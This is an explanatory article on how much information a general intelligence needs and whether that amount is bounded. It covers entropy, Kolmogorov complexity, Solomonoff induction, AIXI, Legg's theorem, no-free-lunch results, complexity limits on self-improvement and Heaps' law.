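# How much knowledge general intelligence needs, and whether the amount is bounded

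## What does it mean to measure the knowledge an intelligence needs?

A general intelligence is a system, living or artificial, that can do well at a wide range of tasks. It uses information that it starts with, learns or looks up. Researchers in computer science, neuroscience and artificial intelligence have tried to work out how much information it needs and whether that amount has a limit. Their figures for a human range from under a gigabyte for the genome to tens of terabytes for the connections in the brain. Much of that range comes from researchers using the same name for different quantities.

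The units for measuring knowledge come from two theories. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures how much information is needed on average to report something uncertain. Algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed independently in the 1960s, measures how much information is needed to produce one particular object by computer.

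### Bits and entropy

A bit is the information that settles one choice between two equally likely possibilities. Eight bits make a byte. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, credited the word to J. W. Tukey and pointed out that a device with two stable positions can store one bit. N such devices can store N bits, because together they have 2ᴺ possible states. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of equally likely possibilities, so a decimal digit, which has ten possibilities, carries about 3.32 bits. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, give the example of the game Twenty Questions, where the answers to twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions provide 20 bits, enough to pick one item out of about a million.

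Most possibilities are not equally likely, and a good code takes advantage of that. Shannon entropy is the average number of bits needed to report an outcome drawn from a known probability distribution. If the outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

A toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none, because the outcome is certain. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives the example of a race between eight horses. If all eight had the same chance, naming the winner would take 3 bits. In the example, the favourite wins half the time, the next three horses win with probabilities of a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth, and the other four each win one race in 64. Using shorter codes for likelier winners,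 from one binary digit for the favourite to six for each outsider, reduces the average to 2 bits. No code that lets a reader recover the winners has a lower average.

As in the horse race, the outcomes in English text are not equally likely. If the 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry about 4.75 bits. Zheng and Meister use a figure of about 1 bit, from Shannon's later work, because a reader can guess most letters from the ones before. A plain text file usually uses 8 bits per character, so its size is roughly eight times the information it contains.

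Measuring knowledge in bits ignores its meaning, which Shannon set aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". Weaver wrote in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction* that a message full of meaning and one that is pure nonsense can carry the same amount of information. A figure in bits measures how much space knowledge takes up, not whether it is true or useful.

### Kolmogorov complexity

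Entropy requires a probability distribution, and nobody has one for a finished program or for everything one person knows. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't need one. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal computer, meaning a computer that, with enough memory, can run any program that any other computer can run.

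A program can produce a million-digit string that repeats 01 to the end by printing "01" 500,000 times. The number 500,000 takes 19 bits to write down, and the instructions to repeat and print take perhaps a few hundred more. But there is almost certainly no shorter way to produce a million random decimal digits than to list them, which takes about 3.32 million bits, or 415 kilobytes. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) explain in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that this is because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one binary string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

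How complex something looks is a poor guide to how complex it is. The digits of π look random, yet a short program can print them indefinitely. Arbital's online reference entry *Algorithmic complexity* gives another example: a program that prints all possible books in order is much simpler than one that prints only *Romeo and Juliet*. The first program needs only a rule for running through the combinations of letters, while the second must contain the play in some form.

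Kolmogorov complexity is highest for pure noise, so a million random digits score higher than a physics textbook of the same length. For that reason, the statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the notebook *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015), doubts that it is a useful measure of complexity in the ordinary sense. We therefore can't measure what a system needs by compressing everything in its memory. A better measure is the length of the shortest program, including any data it carries, that does a given job. That program would leave out noise, which would only make it longer. Shalizi's notebook also includes a proof that, for outcomes drawn from a known distribution, the average Kolmogorov complexity equals the Shannon entropy, up to a constant.

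K(x) measures the length of the shortest program that outputs x, regardless of how long that program takes to run. The running time may exceed the age of the universe, so some variants add a penalty for computing time.

### The choice of computer

The definition mentions a fixed universal computer, and a different computer may need programs of a different length. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two universal computers or programming languages there is a constant C such that, for every string x,

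|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C.

The proof uses a translator from Java to LISP, written in LISP. Putting it in front of the shortest Java program for x gives a LISP program for x. The LISP complexity of x therefore exceeds the Java complexity by at most the length of the translator, which is the same for every x. A translator from LISP to Java gives the corresponding bound in the other direction.

Kolmogorov thought that C should be hundreds of bits for reasonable choices, not tens of thousands, so the complexity of *War and Peace* is effectively a definite number (1965 paper, quoted in Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff's 2004 *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*). That is right for a novel, because three million characters at about 1 bit each make three million bits, and a few hundred more or less hardly matter. But a two-kilobyte program has only 16,000 bits. A discrepancy of a few hundred bits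 would shift that estimate by a few per cent, and one of tens of thousands would be larger than the whole estimate.

The theorem doesn't limit the size of C. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to rig the result by adding one rule to an ordinary language, so that a very short program runs a long program chosen in advance. The new language is still universal and the theorem still holds, but that program's output now has a tiny complexity. Something similar can happen without any intent to cheat. A programmer who fits a learning system into five kilobytes by calling on a large mathematical library has moved most of the system into the language. Estimates in kilobytes should therefore specify the language and include the size of any libraries. A ten-kilobyte translator changes a one-gigabyte estimate by only one part in 100,000, so the choice of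 language can be ignored at that scale.

### Why a working program gives only an upper bound

No program can take an arbitrary string and return its Kolmogorov complexity. Bédard's proof builds on the Berry paradox, which concerns "the smallest number that has no description of twenty syllables or fewer". The phrase describes that number in exactly twenty syllables, which contradicts the definition.

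The same argument works with bits in place of syllables. Suppose a program could compute K for any string. With a little more code, it could go through all strings in order and print the first one whose K exceeds a million bits. Suppose the code comes to 10,000 bits, not counting the number one million, which takes about 40 bits to write. The full program of about 10,040 bits would then print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so no program can compute K.

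We can't compute K(x) by trying every program in turn, from the shortest up, because some programs run forever and no general method can identify them. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) describes a way to approximate it instead. We run every candidate program for a limited number of steps, record the length of the shortest one that has printed x and stopped, and then repeat with more steps. The recorded length never rises, and it eventually reaches K(x). But there is no test for whether it has reached K(x), since a shorter program that will print x may still be running.

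It is easier to show that an amount of knowledge is enough for intelligence, which gives an upper bound, than to show that it is necessary, which gives a lower bound. If someone builds a generally intelligent program of one gigabyte, then one gigabyte is enough, but one megabyte might be too. A long, unsuccessful search for a smaller program is only weak evidence that none exists. Proving a lower bound is also hard. Chaitin showed, and Bédard also proves, that for any consistent system of axioms there is a threshold such that the system cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds it, even though the complexity of all but finitely many strings does.

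Entropy sets a lower bound on the average amount of information a system needs. To recite a million coin tosses it has witnessed, a system must hold about a million bits on average, however well it is programmed. The same is true of any set of incompressible facts, which can't be derived from other knowledge and so must be stored or looked up.

### Five quantities that get confused

"What an intelligence knows" can refer to at least five quantities. The starting program is everything a system has before it begins to learn. Acquired knowledge is the information it has taken in from experience or training data and still holds. An external store is information it can look up but does not hold itself, such as the contents of a library. Storage capacity is the most information its memory could hold. Data seen is all the information that has ever reached the system, including what it did not keep.

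Shannon distinguished a channel's capacity from the information it carries. A teletype with 32 symbols can carry at most 5 bits per symbol, but how much it carries depends on what people send. In algorithmic information theory, K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input, so y can represent an external store. A novel may have a complexity of millions of bits on its own, but given a library of a billion books that includes it, a short program plus about 30 bits to identify the book is enough to output it.

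The quantities differ widely even for one person. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, each worth at most 2 bits because it has four possibilities. *Lost in translation* bases its ceiling on this, though the genome covers the whole body as well as the brain. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about 10⁹ bits per second, while people type, memorise or otherwise act on information at about 10 bits per second. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (Cook, 2026) extends the lower rate over a hundred years without sleep to get a rough ceiling on what a person could acquire. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that this rate is contested, and Zheng and Meister's own list puts reading alone at 28 to 45 bits per second. Cook estimates storage capacity by multiplying 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, by 5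 bits each. *Artificial Stupidity* allows one bit per synapse and cites Alan Turing's range of 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. The number of bits per synapse is close to a guess, because no one knows exactly how synapses encode information.

The example language model has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters. They measured capacity by training models of several sizes on random data, which has no patterns to learn and so can be reproduced only by memorising it. Memorisation levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares this with an earlier estimate of 2 bits, which came from made-up facts. The other entries for the model rest on assumptions chosen for illustration: 50 kilobytes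 of training code, 16 bits of memory for each parameter, and a trillion characters of English training text at 1 bit each.

| Quantity | One person, over 100 years | One language model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | at most 6 × 10⁹ bits (0.75 gigabytes) | 4 × 10⁵ bits (50 kilobytes), plus software libraries |
| Acquired knowledge | at most about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits (under 4 gigabytes) | at most about 5 × 10⁹ bits (0.7 gigabytes) |
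| Storage capacity | about 5 × 10¹⁴ bits (50 to 60 terabytes) | 2.4 × 10¹⁰ bits (3 gigabytes) |
| Data seen | about 3 × 10¹⁸ bits (400 petabytes) | about 10¹² bits (125 gigabytes) |
| External store | books, other people, the internet | whatever it has permission to search |

The person's sensory data are about 500 million times the size of the genome, and the model's training text is almost 200 times the most it could memorise. Comparisons across the rows can easily mislead. For example, the genome and the model's memory are nearly equal, at 6 and 5 billion bits, but the match is meaningless because the genome is a starting program and the model's memory holds acquired knowledge.

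Capacity misleads in a similar way. *Comments and General Discussion on "The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity and Size"* argues from Chaitin's work that nothing can be more complex than the program and data that produced it. An embryo has only about a gigabyte of genetic information to build from, so a full wiring diagram of the brain should be hugely redundant. This holds for whatever the genome alone determines. But experience and the accidents of growth are also data, so the argument does not limit how much information an adult brain contains.

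### Finite and bounded

If a task has a limited number of possible situations, and each has an acceptable response of limited length, then the task needs only finitely many bits of knowledge, because a table of situations and responses is enough. A table of the products of every pair of ten-digit numbers would have 10²⁰ entries and take over 10²¹ bits, whereas the multiplication method taught in schools fits in a program of a few thousand bits. Since the amount is finite either way, it is not very informative to say that an intelligence needs a finite amount of knowledge for a fixed set of tasks.

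It is harder to say whether the amount is bounded. Suppose we have a series of task sets, each containing the one before, and we find the fewest bits of knowledge a system needs to handle each set. This minimum never falls as the sets grow, because a system that can handle a larger set can also handle the smaller ones inside it. The amount is bounded if some fixed number of bits is enough for every set in the series. But each set could need a finite number of bits while the minimum grew without limit, just as every whole number is finite but there is no largest one.

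As a task gets larger, the knowledge it requires can stay fixed or keep growing. The multiplication method taught in school works for numbers of any length, so longer problems take more scratch paper and time but no more knowledge. Memorizing random telephone numbers takes more knowledge with each number added. One seven-digit number takes about 23 bits and a million of them take about 23 million, and the total grows without limit. For some tasks, the knowledge required keeps growing but ever more slowly. To print exactly the first n digits of π and stop, a program must contain n, and doubling n adds only about one bit.

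The amount of knowledge needed can also grow without any new tasks, if existing tasks demand more accuracy. If a prediction depends on a measured quantity that can't be derived from any known law, each additional decimal place of accuracy requires another 3.32 bits, so thirty decimal places require ten times as many bits as three.

Which of these patterns intelligence follows depends on which definition of "general intelligence" we use. If it means matching an ordinary adult at a fixed list of jobs, the amount of knowledge needed is finite, and only its size is in doubt. Another definition requires success in every environment a computer program could describe, where an environment is whatever the system observes and acts on. The list of tasks is then endless, and no task is the hardest, so the knowledge needed is bounded only if a single program that learns as it goes can handle every environment.

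## How short can a program for general intelligence be?

The shortest possible starting program would contain only a method of learning and leave everything else to experience. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter described such a method in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), an ideal agent named AIXI whose definition fits on one line. But Shane Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2018, first published in 2006) that a program able to learn every pattern up to a given complexity must itself be roughly that complex. The two results are compatible because no computer can run AIXI, and because Legg's theorem covers patterns that may never occur in the real world.

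### Solomonoff prediction

Both results build on a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The method predicts each bit in a sequence from the bits before it. Forecasting the weather, continuing a number series and sorting pictures into classes all fit this form once the data are encoded as bits.

Solomonoff's predictor starts with every possible program for a fixed universal computer and gives each one a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits. As data arrive, the predictor drops every program whose output disagrees with them. To predict the next bit, it compares the total weight of the surviving programs that print 0 next with the total weight of those that print 1. Suppose that after twenty bits of 010101… only two programs survive: a 20-bit program that alternates forever, and a 30-bit program that alternates for twenty bits and then prints only 1s. The first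 program is 10 bits shorter, so it has 2¹⁰ times the weight, and the odds are 1,024 to 1 that the next bit is 0.

In symbols, the weight of a string x is

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, and the probability that a 1 comes next is ξ(x1)/ξ(x). We can also read ξ(x) as the chance that a universal computer's output begins with x when its program comes from coin tosses.

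Hutter derives a limit on the predictor's total error. In a simple version of the argument, some program of K bits generates the sequence. That program always survives, so the total surviving weight never falls below 2^(−K). Whenever the predictor gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less, the surviving weight falls by at least half, which can happen at most K times. The predictor can therefore make at most 1,000 such errors on a sequence with a 1,000-bit program, however long the sequence runs. For data that involve chance, *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) describes a similar limit, in which the learner's total error is at most the number of bits a teacher would need to tell it the truth.

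The predictor can therefore start with no facts about the world, but it may make up to one mistake for each missing bit. Information given at the start lowers this limit. Hutter shows that if the learner first receives a description z, the relevant complexity falls from that of the environment alone to that of the environment given z. If a textbook contains 600 of the 1,000 bits, the limit drops to about 400 mistakes. It makes little difference whether those 600 bits are in the starting program or arrive as the first data, and Hutter remarks that the boundary between building knowledge in and training is not sharp.

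No computer can carry out this method exactly. Some of the surviving programs will not yet have printed their next bit, and no general test can determine whether they ever will. Running the programs for longer gives a rising lower bound on ξ(x). But a prediction is a ratio of two such numbers, and the ratio can move in either direction as the calculation continues. The philosopher Sterkenburg (2026) points out in a critical review, *Solomonoff induction*, that the approximations converge on the right prediction, but each one is not guaranteed to be closer than the one before.

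### AIXI

AIXI extends Solomonoff's method from predicting to acting. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action and receives an observation and a reward. Its task is to collect as much reward as possible up to some horizon. If we knew the environment, we could calculate the best action. Since we don't, Hutter replaces the true environment with a weighted mixture of every environment that a program could describe.

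In each cycle, AIXI keeps all the environment programs q that fit the history so far. For every possible policy p (a rule that chooses an action after any history), it works out the reward V(p, q) that the policy would earn in each environment from now until the horizon. It then takes the first action of the policy that maximises

Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) V(p, q),

where the sum runs over the surviving environments. There is nothing in this formula about language, physics or people. If the environment contains them, the agent must learn about them from what it observes.

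No agent earns more reward than AIXI on average over all computable environments weighted in this way. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that this average is also a proposed measure of intelligence, on which AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. Neither AIXI nor the measure is computable. A program can approximate the mixture AIXI uses from below, but not AIXI itself, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025).

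The best agent on average can still do badly in a particular environment. Hutter gives an example with two possible worlds. In each, the agent's first action determines whether it gets a reward of 1 or 0 in every later cycle, and the right action in one world is the wrong one in the other. No agent can do well in both, because it must choose before it has evidence of which world it is in. An agent missing this one bit of information can lose all later reward, whereas in pure prediction a missing bit leads to at most one mistake.

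A robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stop for good, before it has had a chance to learn about charging. Hutter concludes that an autonomous robot cannot start from scratch and needs some built-in abilities to survive while it learns. Animals have reflexes for this, and many also have a protected childhood. An agent that must look after itself from the first day may therefore need a longer starting program than one with a guardian.

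### A version that a computer could run

Hutter also constructed a computable agent, AIXItl. Its user sets three limits: the maximum length l of the programs it considers, the number of steps t that each program may take per cycle, and the maximum length P of the proofs it checks.

1. Write out every string of P bits and keep those that are valid proofs that some program never overestimates its own future reward.
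2. Collect the programs that these proofs are about, and discard any that are longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program for up to t steps. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. If it runs out of time, its estimate counts as zero.
4. Take the action that comes with the highest estimate.

The proofs prevent a useless program from winning every cycle by printing a huge estimate. They ensure that AIXItl's guaranteed reward estimate is never lower than that of any program within the limits that has such a proof. If one of those programs has human-level ability, AIXItl has that ability too.

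The agent is very short. It consists of fixed code, including a proof checker, and the three numbers l, t and P, so its length grows only with the logarithm of l × t × P. If programs may be a megabyte long and run for 10¹⁵ steps, and proofs may be a billion bits long, the three numbers take about 100 bits to write down. Some forum writers put the fixed code at about a page, or a few hundred lines.

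The running time is enormous. Each cycle takes time proportional to 2^l × t, and checking the proofs beforehand takes time proportional to P² × 2^P. Even if the programs are at most 1,000 bits (125 bytes) long, each cycle has to run about 10³⁰¹ of them. The proofs are typically much longer than the programs, so checking them takes even longer than running the programs. Scaled-down versions run on ordinary computers but lose most of the generality. Forum users describe one that is three megabytes, mostly mathematical libraries, and handles only toy problems.

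### Searching for an intelligent program

A simpler argument for a short program doesn't use rewards or proofs. Suppose we write a program that goes through all other programs from the shortest up, runs each for a limited time on a set of hard questions, and prints the first one that passes. If any program is intelligent enough to pass within the time limit, the search will print one that passes. The printed program may be gigabytes long, but its Kolmogorov complexity is no more than the length of the search program, including the questions and the time limit, because the search program outputs it. If we add an instruction to run whatever the search finds, the search program itself becomes intelligent, after a very long delay. Some forum writers estimate that the search program would take less than a megabyte.

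The argument is valid, but the estimate leaves out computing time. To reach programs of one megabyte, or 8 million bits, the search would have to go through about 2^8,000,000 candidates, a number with some 2.4 million digits. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't include this work. A program that performs well at a useful speed can be far longer than the shortest program that would eventually perform as well, and to find the faster program, the search has to use the computing time that the program later saves its users.

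AlphaZero, a system that reached superhuman strength at board games by playing against itself, shows the same gap at a scale that existing computers can handle. The rules of the games and the learning algorithm are short, while the trained network is large. Since the rules, the algorithm and a record of any random choices are enough to recreate the network, its Kolmogorov complexity is small compared with its size. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that it would clearly be wrong to conclude that AlphaZero learned almost nothing. Anyone without the computing power to repeat the training has to store the trained network.

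Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that takes this into account. For a given time limit, they look for the program that minimizes its own length plus the number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The length of that program is the *epiplexity* of the data, the amount of structure that an observer with that much computing time can learn. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, in which a few rules turn cells on a grid on and off. With enough computing time, an observer needs only the rules. An observer with less time benefits from learning about the shapes that emerge and how they move and collide. That knowledge takes up far more space than the rules, so by this measure computation can create information.

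The megabyte estimate also leaves the tests mostly unspecified. Some problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. But the shortest program that passes a factoring test can only factor numbers. A fixed list of 1,000 yes-or-no questions doesn't require general ability either, because a 1,000-bit table can hold all the answers. The test must be so varied that the shortest program that passes it has general ability. That variety must either be contained in the test or be generated by a short program.

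A short program can generate random artificial environments and grade the results. A search using this test would find something that learns well in simple computable worlds, but that might not be able to practise medicine. Hutter notes that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because even defining those problems precisely is difficult. A test of driving needs roads, weather and other drivers. These can come from a simulation, whose length counts towards the program's, or from the real world, which then serves as an external store of information. Specifying the goal also takes some number of bits. Nobody has written such a test, so for human-like abilities the megabyte is a guess about the length of the search program alone.

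### Legg's theorem

Legg's theorem seems to rule out a short program, even one with unlimited computing time, memory and data. The predictor only has to be a program that always produces a guess, and it counts as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however many it makes first.

A short predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, if a sequence is a million random bits followed by zeros forever, the shortest program that outputs it is about a million bits long, but a predictor that always outputs 0 makes no mistakes after the first million bits. A slightly longer predictor can learn any sequence that repeats one block forever, even if the block is a billion random bits.

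But every predictor fails on some sequence, and Legg shows how to construct one. At each step, we run the predictor on the bits so far and write down the opposite of its guess. Suppose the predictor guesses 0 first and then always repeats the last bit it saw. Its first guess is 0, so the sequence starts with 1. It then guesses 1, so the next bit is 0, and so on. The result is 101010…, a simple alternating pattern that this predictor gets wrong at every step. A predictor that outputs probabilities also fails, because we can always choose a bit to which it gives a probability of one half or less. Sterkenburg traces the argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a universal method of induction.

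This contrary sequence is not much more complex than the predictor. A program for it needs only the predictor and a few instructions for reversing the guesses. If p is the predictor, ω the contrary sequence and c the length of the extra instructions, then

K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c.

The theorem follows almost at once. Suppose that p can learn every sequence whose complexity is n or less. It can't learn ω, so the complexity of ω must be greater than n. Therefore n < K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c, which means that

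K(p) > n − c.

A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to a million bits must have a complexity of at least about a million bits.

Legg also proves that a predictor hardly longer than this is enough. To predict the next bit, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel and uses one that matches the data so far. Some programs stop printing, and the predictor can't tell whether to keep waiting for them, so Legg builds in the number of programs that print forever, h. The predictor waits until h programs have printed enough bits, then uses the first of them that matches the data. The wait always ends because h programs print forever, and once the sequence is long enough, only those programs get that far. There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of up to n bits, so h takes at most about n + 1 bits to write down, plus about 2 log₂ n bits to mark where it ends. For n = 1,000,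 that makes about 1,021 bits, plus a fixed amount of code.

The knowledge needed is thus finite for each n, at about n bits, but has no upper limit as n grows. Legg also constructs single sequences that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn, so where one short predictor fails, another won't always succeed. He combines all the shorter predictors into one that always follows whichever has made the fewest mistakes so far, then takes the sequence that contradicts its every prediction, on which every predictor in the combination keeps making mistakes forever.

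The theorem has a consequence like Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For any consistent system of axioms, there is a number m such that when n is greater than m, the system can't prove that any particular program learns all sequences of complexity up to n. If it could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one, then print the predictor it describes. The search program needs only some fixed code and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. The predictor's complexity would then be not much more than log₂ n, but by the theorem it must be about n. Legg puts m at around 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, for reasonable choices of axioms and computer. He concludes that developing very powerful predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

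### How a short program can still be enough

The theorem applies only to computable predictors, so AIXI and Solomonoff's predictor don't contradict it. AIXItl is computable and short, so it must fail on many sequences. Its guarantee is also weaker, because it only has to match programs that stay within its limits and come with a proof.

The sequences that force a predictor to be long are also very slow to compute. Legg proves that one short, fixed predictor can learn every sequence for which some program prints the first n bits in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough n. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs each program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and uses the first one that matches the data to predict the next bit. A program can take about 10⁹⁰ steps to print the first 300 bits, and this limit doubles with each further bit. The proof still works if we replace 2ⁿ with a faster-growing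 function, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ.

If the world is computable and its computing power has anything like ordinary physical limits, this one short program would eventually learn to predict it. Legg's lower bound comes from sequences that no physical process could produce in a reasonable time, and an intelligence doesn't need to predict those.

Hutter suggests that intelligence might be complicated after all, because evolution could have coded something like the number Ω into human genes. Ω is the probability that a universal computer stops when its program comes from coin tosses, and its first n digits contain the answers to about 2ⁿ questions that no algorithm can settle in general. But he also points out that the time needed to calculate the digits of Ω grows faster than any computable function. Evolution has had only a few billion years, so it seems unlikely to have found more than a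 handful of them.

The reply to Legg works only if the predictor has unlimited time. As Legg notes, versions of his theorem also hold for measures of complexity that count computing time, because reversing a guess takes almost no work. For any predictor that takes a second per bit, a program that takes slightly longer can produce a sequence that the predictor gets wrong. An opponent in a game could do this deliberately with a copy of the predictor and an equally fast computer.

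Encryption also produces sequences that a short, fast predictor can't learn, even without an opponent. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret key into a long string of bits, and cryptographers believe that some generators produce output that no practical program can distinguish from coin tosses. The program that produces the string is short and fast, but Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer with realistic computing time, the string is almost entirely random and has almost no structure to learn. A longer starting program would not help much unless it contained the key, so these sequences are not a reason to think that intelligence needs a large store of general knowledge.

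A practical learner can preserve good average performance more easily than good performance on every task. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that an approximation to Solomonoff's method can keep the method's average performance while doing much worse on individual tasks. A short program might therefore be generally intelligent by an average measure and still have gaps that another user would consider disqualifying. If general intelligence means success at every task on a list, filling each gap may require more knowledge or more computing time.

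### No free lunch

Another objection to a short general program comes from the "no free lunch" theorems. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) states one for classification, where a program sees the correct labels for some items and has to guess the rest. If every possible way of labelling the items is equally likely, every algorithm has the same expected error as random guessing on the items it hasn't seen, which is one half with two labels and nine tenths with ten. This is because, among all the labellings that agree with the examples, each label is equally common for any new item. People often take this to mean that a program must have knowledge of its particular field to do well.

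Lattimore and Hutter reply that it is unreasonable to assume that all labellings are equally likely. Under that assumption, a thousand years of blue skies would be no evidence about whether tomorrow's sky will be blue or green. Almost all possible labellings are patternless, so weighting them equally amounts to assuming that the world is noise. Lattimore and Hutter propose using Solomonoff's weights instead, which follow Occam's razor by making simple patterns more likely than complex ones.

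They prove that with Solomonoff's weights, and with labels for all but a fixed number of a very large set of items, some algorithm has an expected error below one half. The proof relies on a single pattern, in which every item has the same label. This pattern is so simple that its weight stays above some fixed positive number however many items there are. An algorithm that bets on it therefore gains a slight advantage. They call the result "extremely weak". They also note that all algorithms tie under some unequal distributions, as they do when all patterns are equally likely.

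Sterkenburg doubts that Occam's razor explains why Solomonoff's predictor succeeds. The predictor succeeds because it gives some weight to every computable possibility, and the same predictors can be defined without mentioning short programs. What counts as short also depends on the choice of universal computer, and two choices can give the same finite sequence very different probabilities. Given any computable predictor, we could design a universal computer for which it counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's method. A program that can actually run can't succeed universally, and it must have some bias that suits certain kinds of data and not others.

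This criticism weakens the claim that Solomonoff's method shows which bias to use, but it doesn't show that a useful bias takes many bits to write down. The biases "prefer short programs in this language", "nearby points tend to be similar" and "the future tends to resemble the past" are all short. The no-free-lunch theorems show that a starting program needs assumptions, but a few short ones may be enough if they suit the world. Whether they do depends on what the world is like, so a theorem about all possible labellings can't settle it.

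### Whether complexity limits self-improvement

If a starting program is short, it is natural to ask how far it can improve itself. One argument says not far. A deterministic program that takes in no data can't produce anything much more complex than itself, because running the program is a way of describing whatever it produces. Suppose that P₁ rewrites itself as P₂, which rewrites itself as P₃, and so on. To describe Pₙ, we need only P₁, the number n and the instruction to carry out that many rewrites. Therefore

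K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + c,

where the two middle terms are the cost of writing down n. A million rounds of rewriting can add about 30 bits, apart from the constant. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) describes a proof of this kind by Matt Mahoney and infers from it that self-improving software could gain very little knowledge in practice.

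The mathematics is sound, but a program can gain a lot of ability with only a small gain in complexity. AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman play with no data beyond the rules, and mathematicians derive new theorems from axioms they already have. These results follow from the rules or axioms, but finding them takes a great deal of computation, and a system that has them is far more capable. A program that spends a year turning slow methods into fast ones may barely raise its Kolmogorov complexity.

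Combined with Legg's theorem, the limit implies that a closed program of 10,000 bits can't turn itself into one that learns every sequence of complexity up to 20,000 bits, unless it goes through something like 2^10,000 rewrites. But the sequences that make this target so hard to reach take extremely long to compute, so falling short of it may make no practical difference.

A second proposed limit is a minimum length below which self-improvement can't begin. In the 1940s John von Neumann studied machines that build copies of themselves and thought they needed a "critical size of complication", though he never defined it precisely. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests measuring it by the length of the shortest description of a self-reproducing machine, and hypothesizes that self-improvement has a similar threshold, which depends on a program's access to its own description.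 The threshold for self-reproduction alone is low, since programs that print their own code can be less than a hundred characters long. A threshold for self-improvement could be much higher, but nobody has measured one.

The same limit does not apply to a program that observes the world, because its later versions also depend on what it has seen. Their complexity can be as high as that of the starting program plus the information in its observations. A camera that sends a million bits per second delivers almost 11 gigabytes in a day. Much of that is repetition or noise, but a system that starts with a few kilobytes could, in principle, acquire terabytes of useful knowledge.

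Some abilities need very little outside information. AlphaZero could determine which chess games it had won from the rules alone, which fit in a few kilobytes. But a system that receives no outside information cannot work out facts about the world, such as a stranger's telephone number, however much it computes.

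## Is there an end to the knowledge worth having?

A system cannot keep storing new facts forever, because any physical object of limited size and energy has only finitely many distinguishable states. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd calculated the limit for the observable universe. Turning all its matter into radiation, which maximises the number of available quantum states, would give a capacity of about 10⁹⁰ bits. Including information held by gravity raises the figure to about 10¹²⁰, though this is provisional because physicists have no complete quantum theory of gravity.

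No system in the observable universe can hold more than this, so any system's knowledge is finite. But the limit is too large to guide an estimate. It is about 10⁷⁵ times the storage capacity that Cook's method gives for a human brain, and 10⁶⁹ times Lloyd's generous estimate for all the computers of 2001. Reaching it would mean recording the state of every particle, which hardly anyone needs to know. In Lloyd's model, the limit also rises with the 1.5th power of the universe's age, as more matter comes into view.

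### New words and rare words

Text gives evidence on a more useful scale. If there were an end to the things worth writing about, writers should eventually run out of new things to name. Heaps' law, also called Herdan's law, describes how the number of distinct words V grows with the length of a text. For a text of n words,

V = c × n^β,

where c is a constant and β is between 0 and 1. Suppose that c is 10 and β is 0.5. The first million words of text then contain 10,000 distinct words, the first 100 million contain 100,000, and the first 10 billion contain a million. If facts followed the same curve, a hundred times more text would yield ten times more facts, and there would never be a last one.

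The law fits real text well, but only over a limited range. Petersen, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2012), in *Languages cool as they expand*, studied over 15 million distinct words in seven languages, drawn from millions of books scanned by Google. Comparing years with more and less printed text, they found exponents of 0.54 for English, 0.65 for Russian and 0.77 for Chinese. *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora* (2024) reports a close fit in six very large collections. But in *Verifying Heaps' law using Google Books Ngram data* (2016), the exponent falls as the collection grows, and *Quadratic Term Correction on Heaps' Law* (2025) also treats the exponent as varying with length. *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) describes the law as typically holding for a few orders of magnitude before vocabulary growth slows further.

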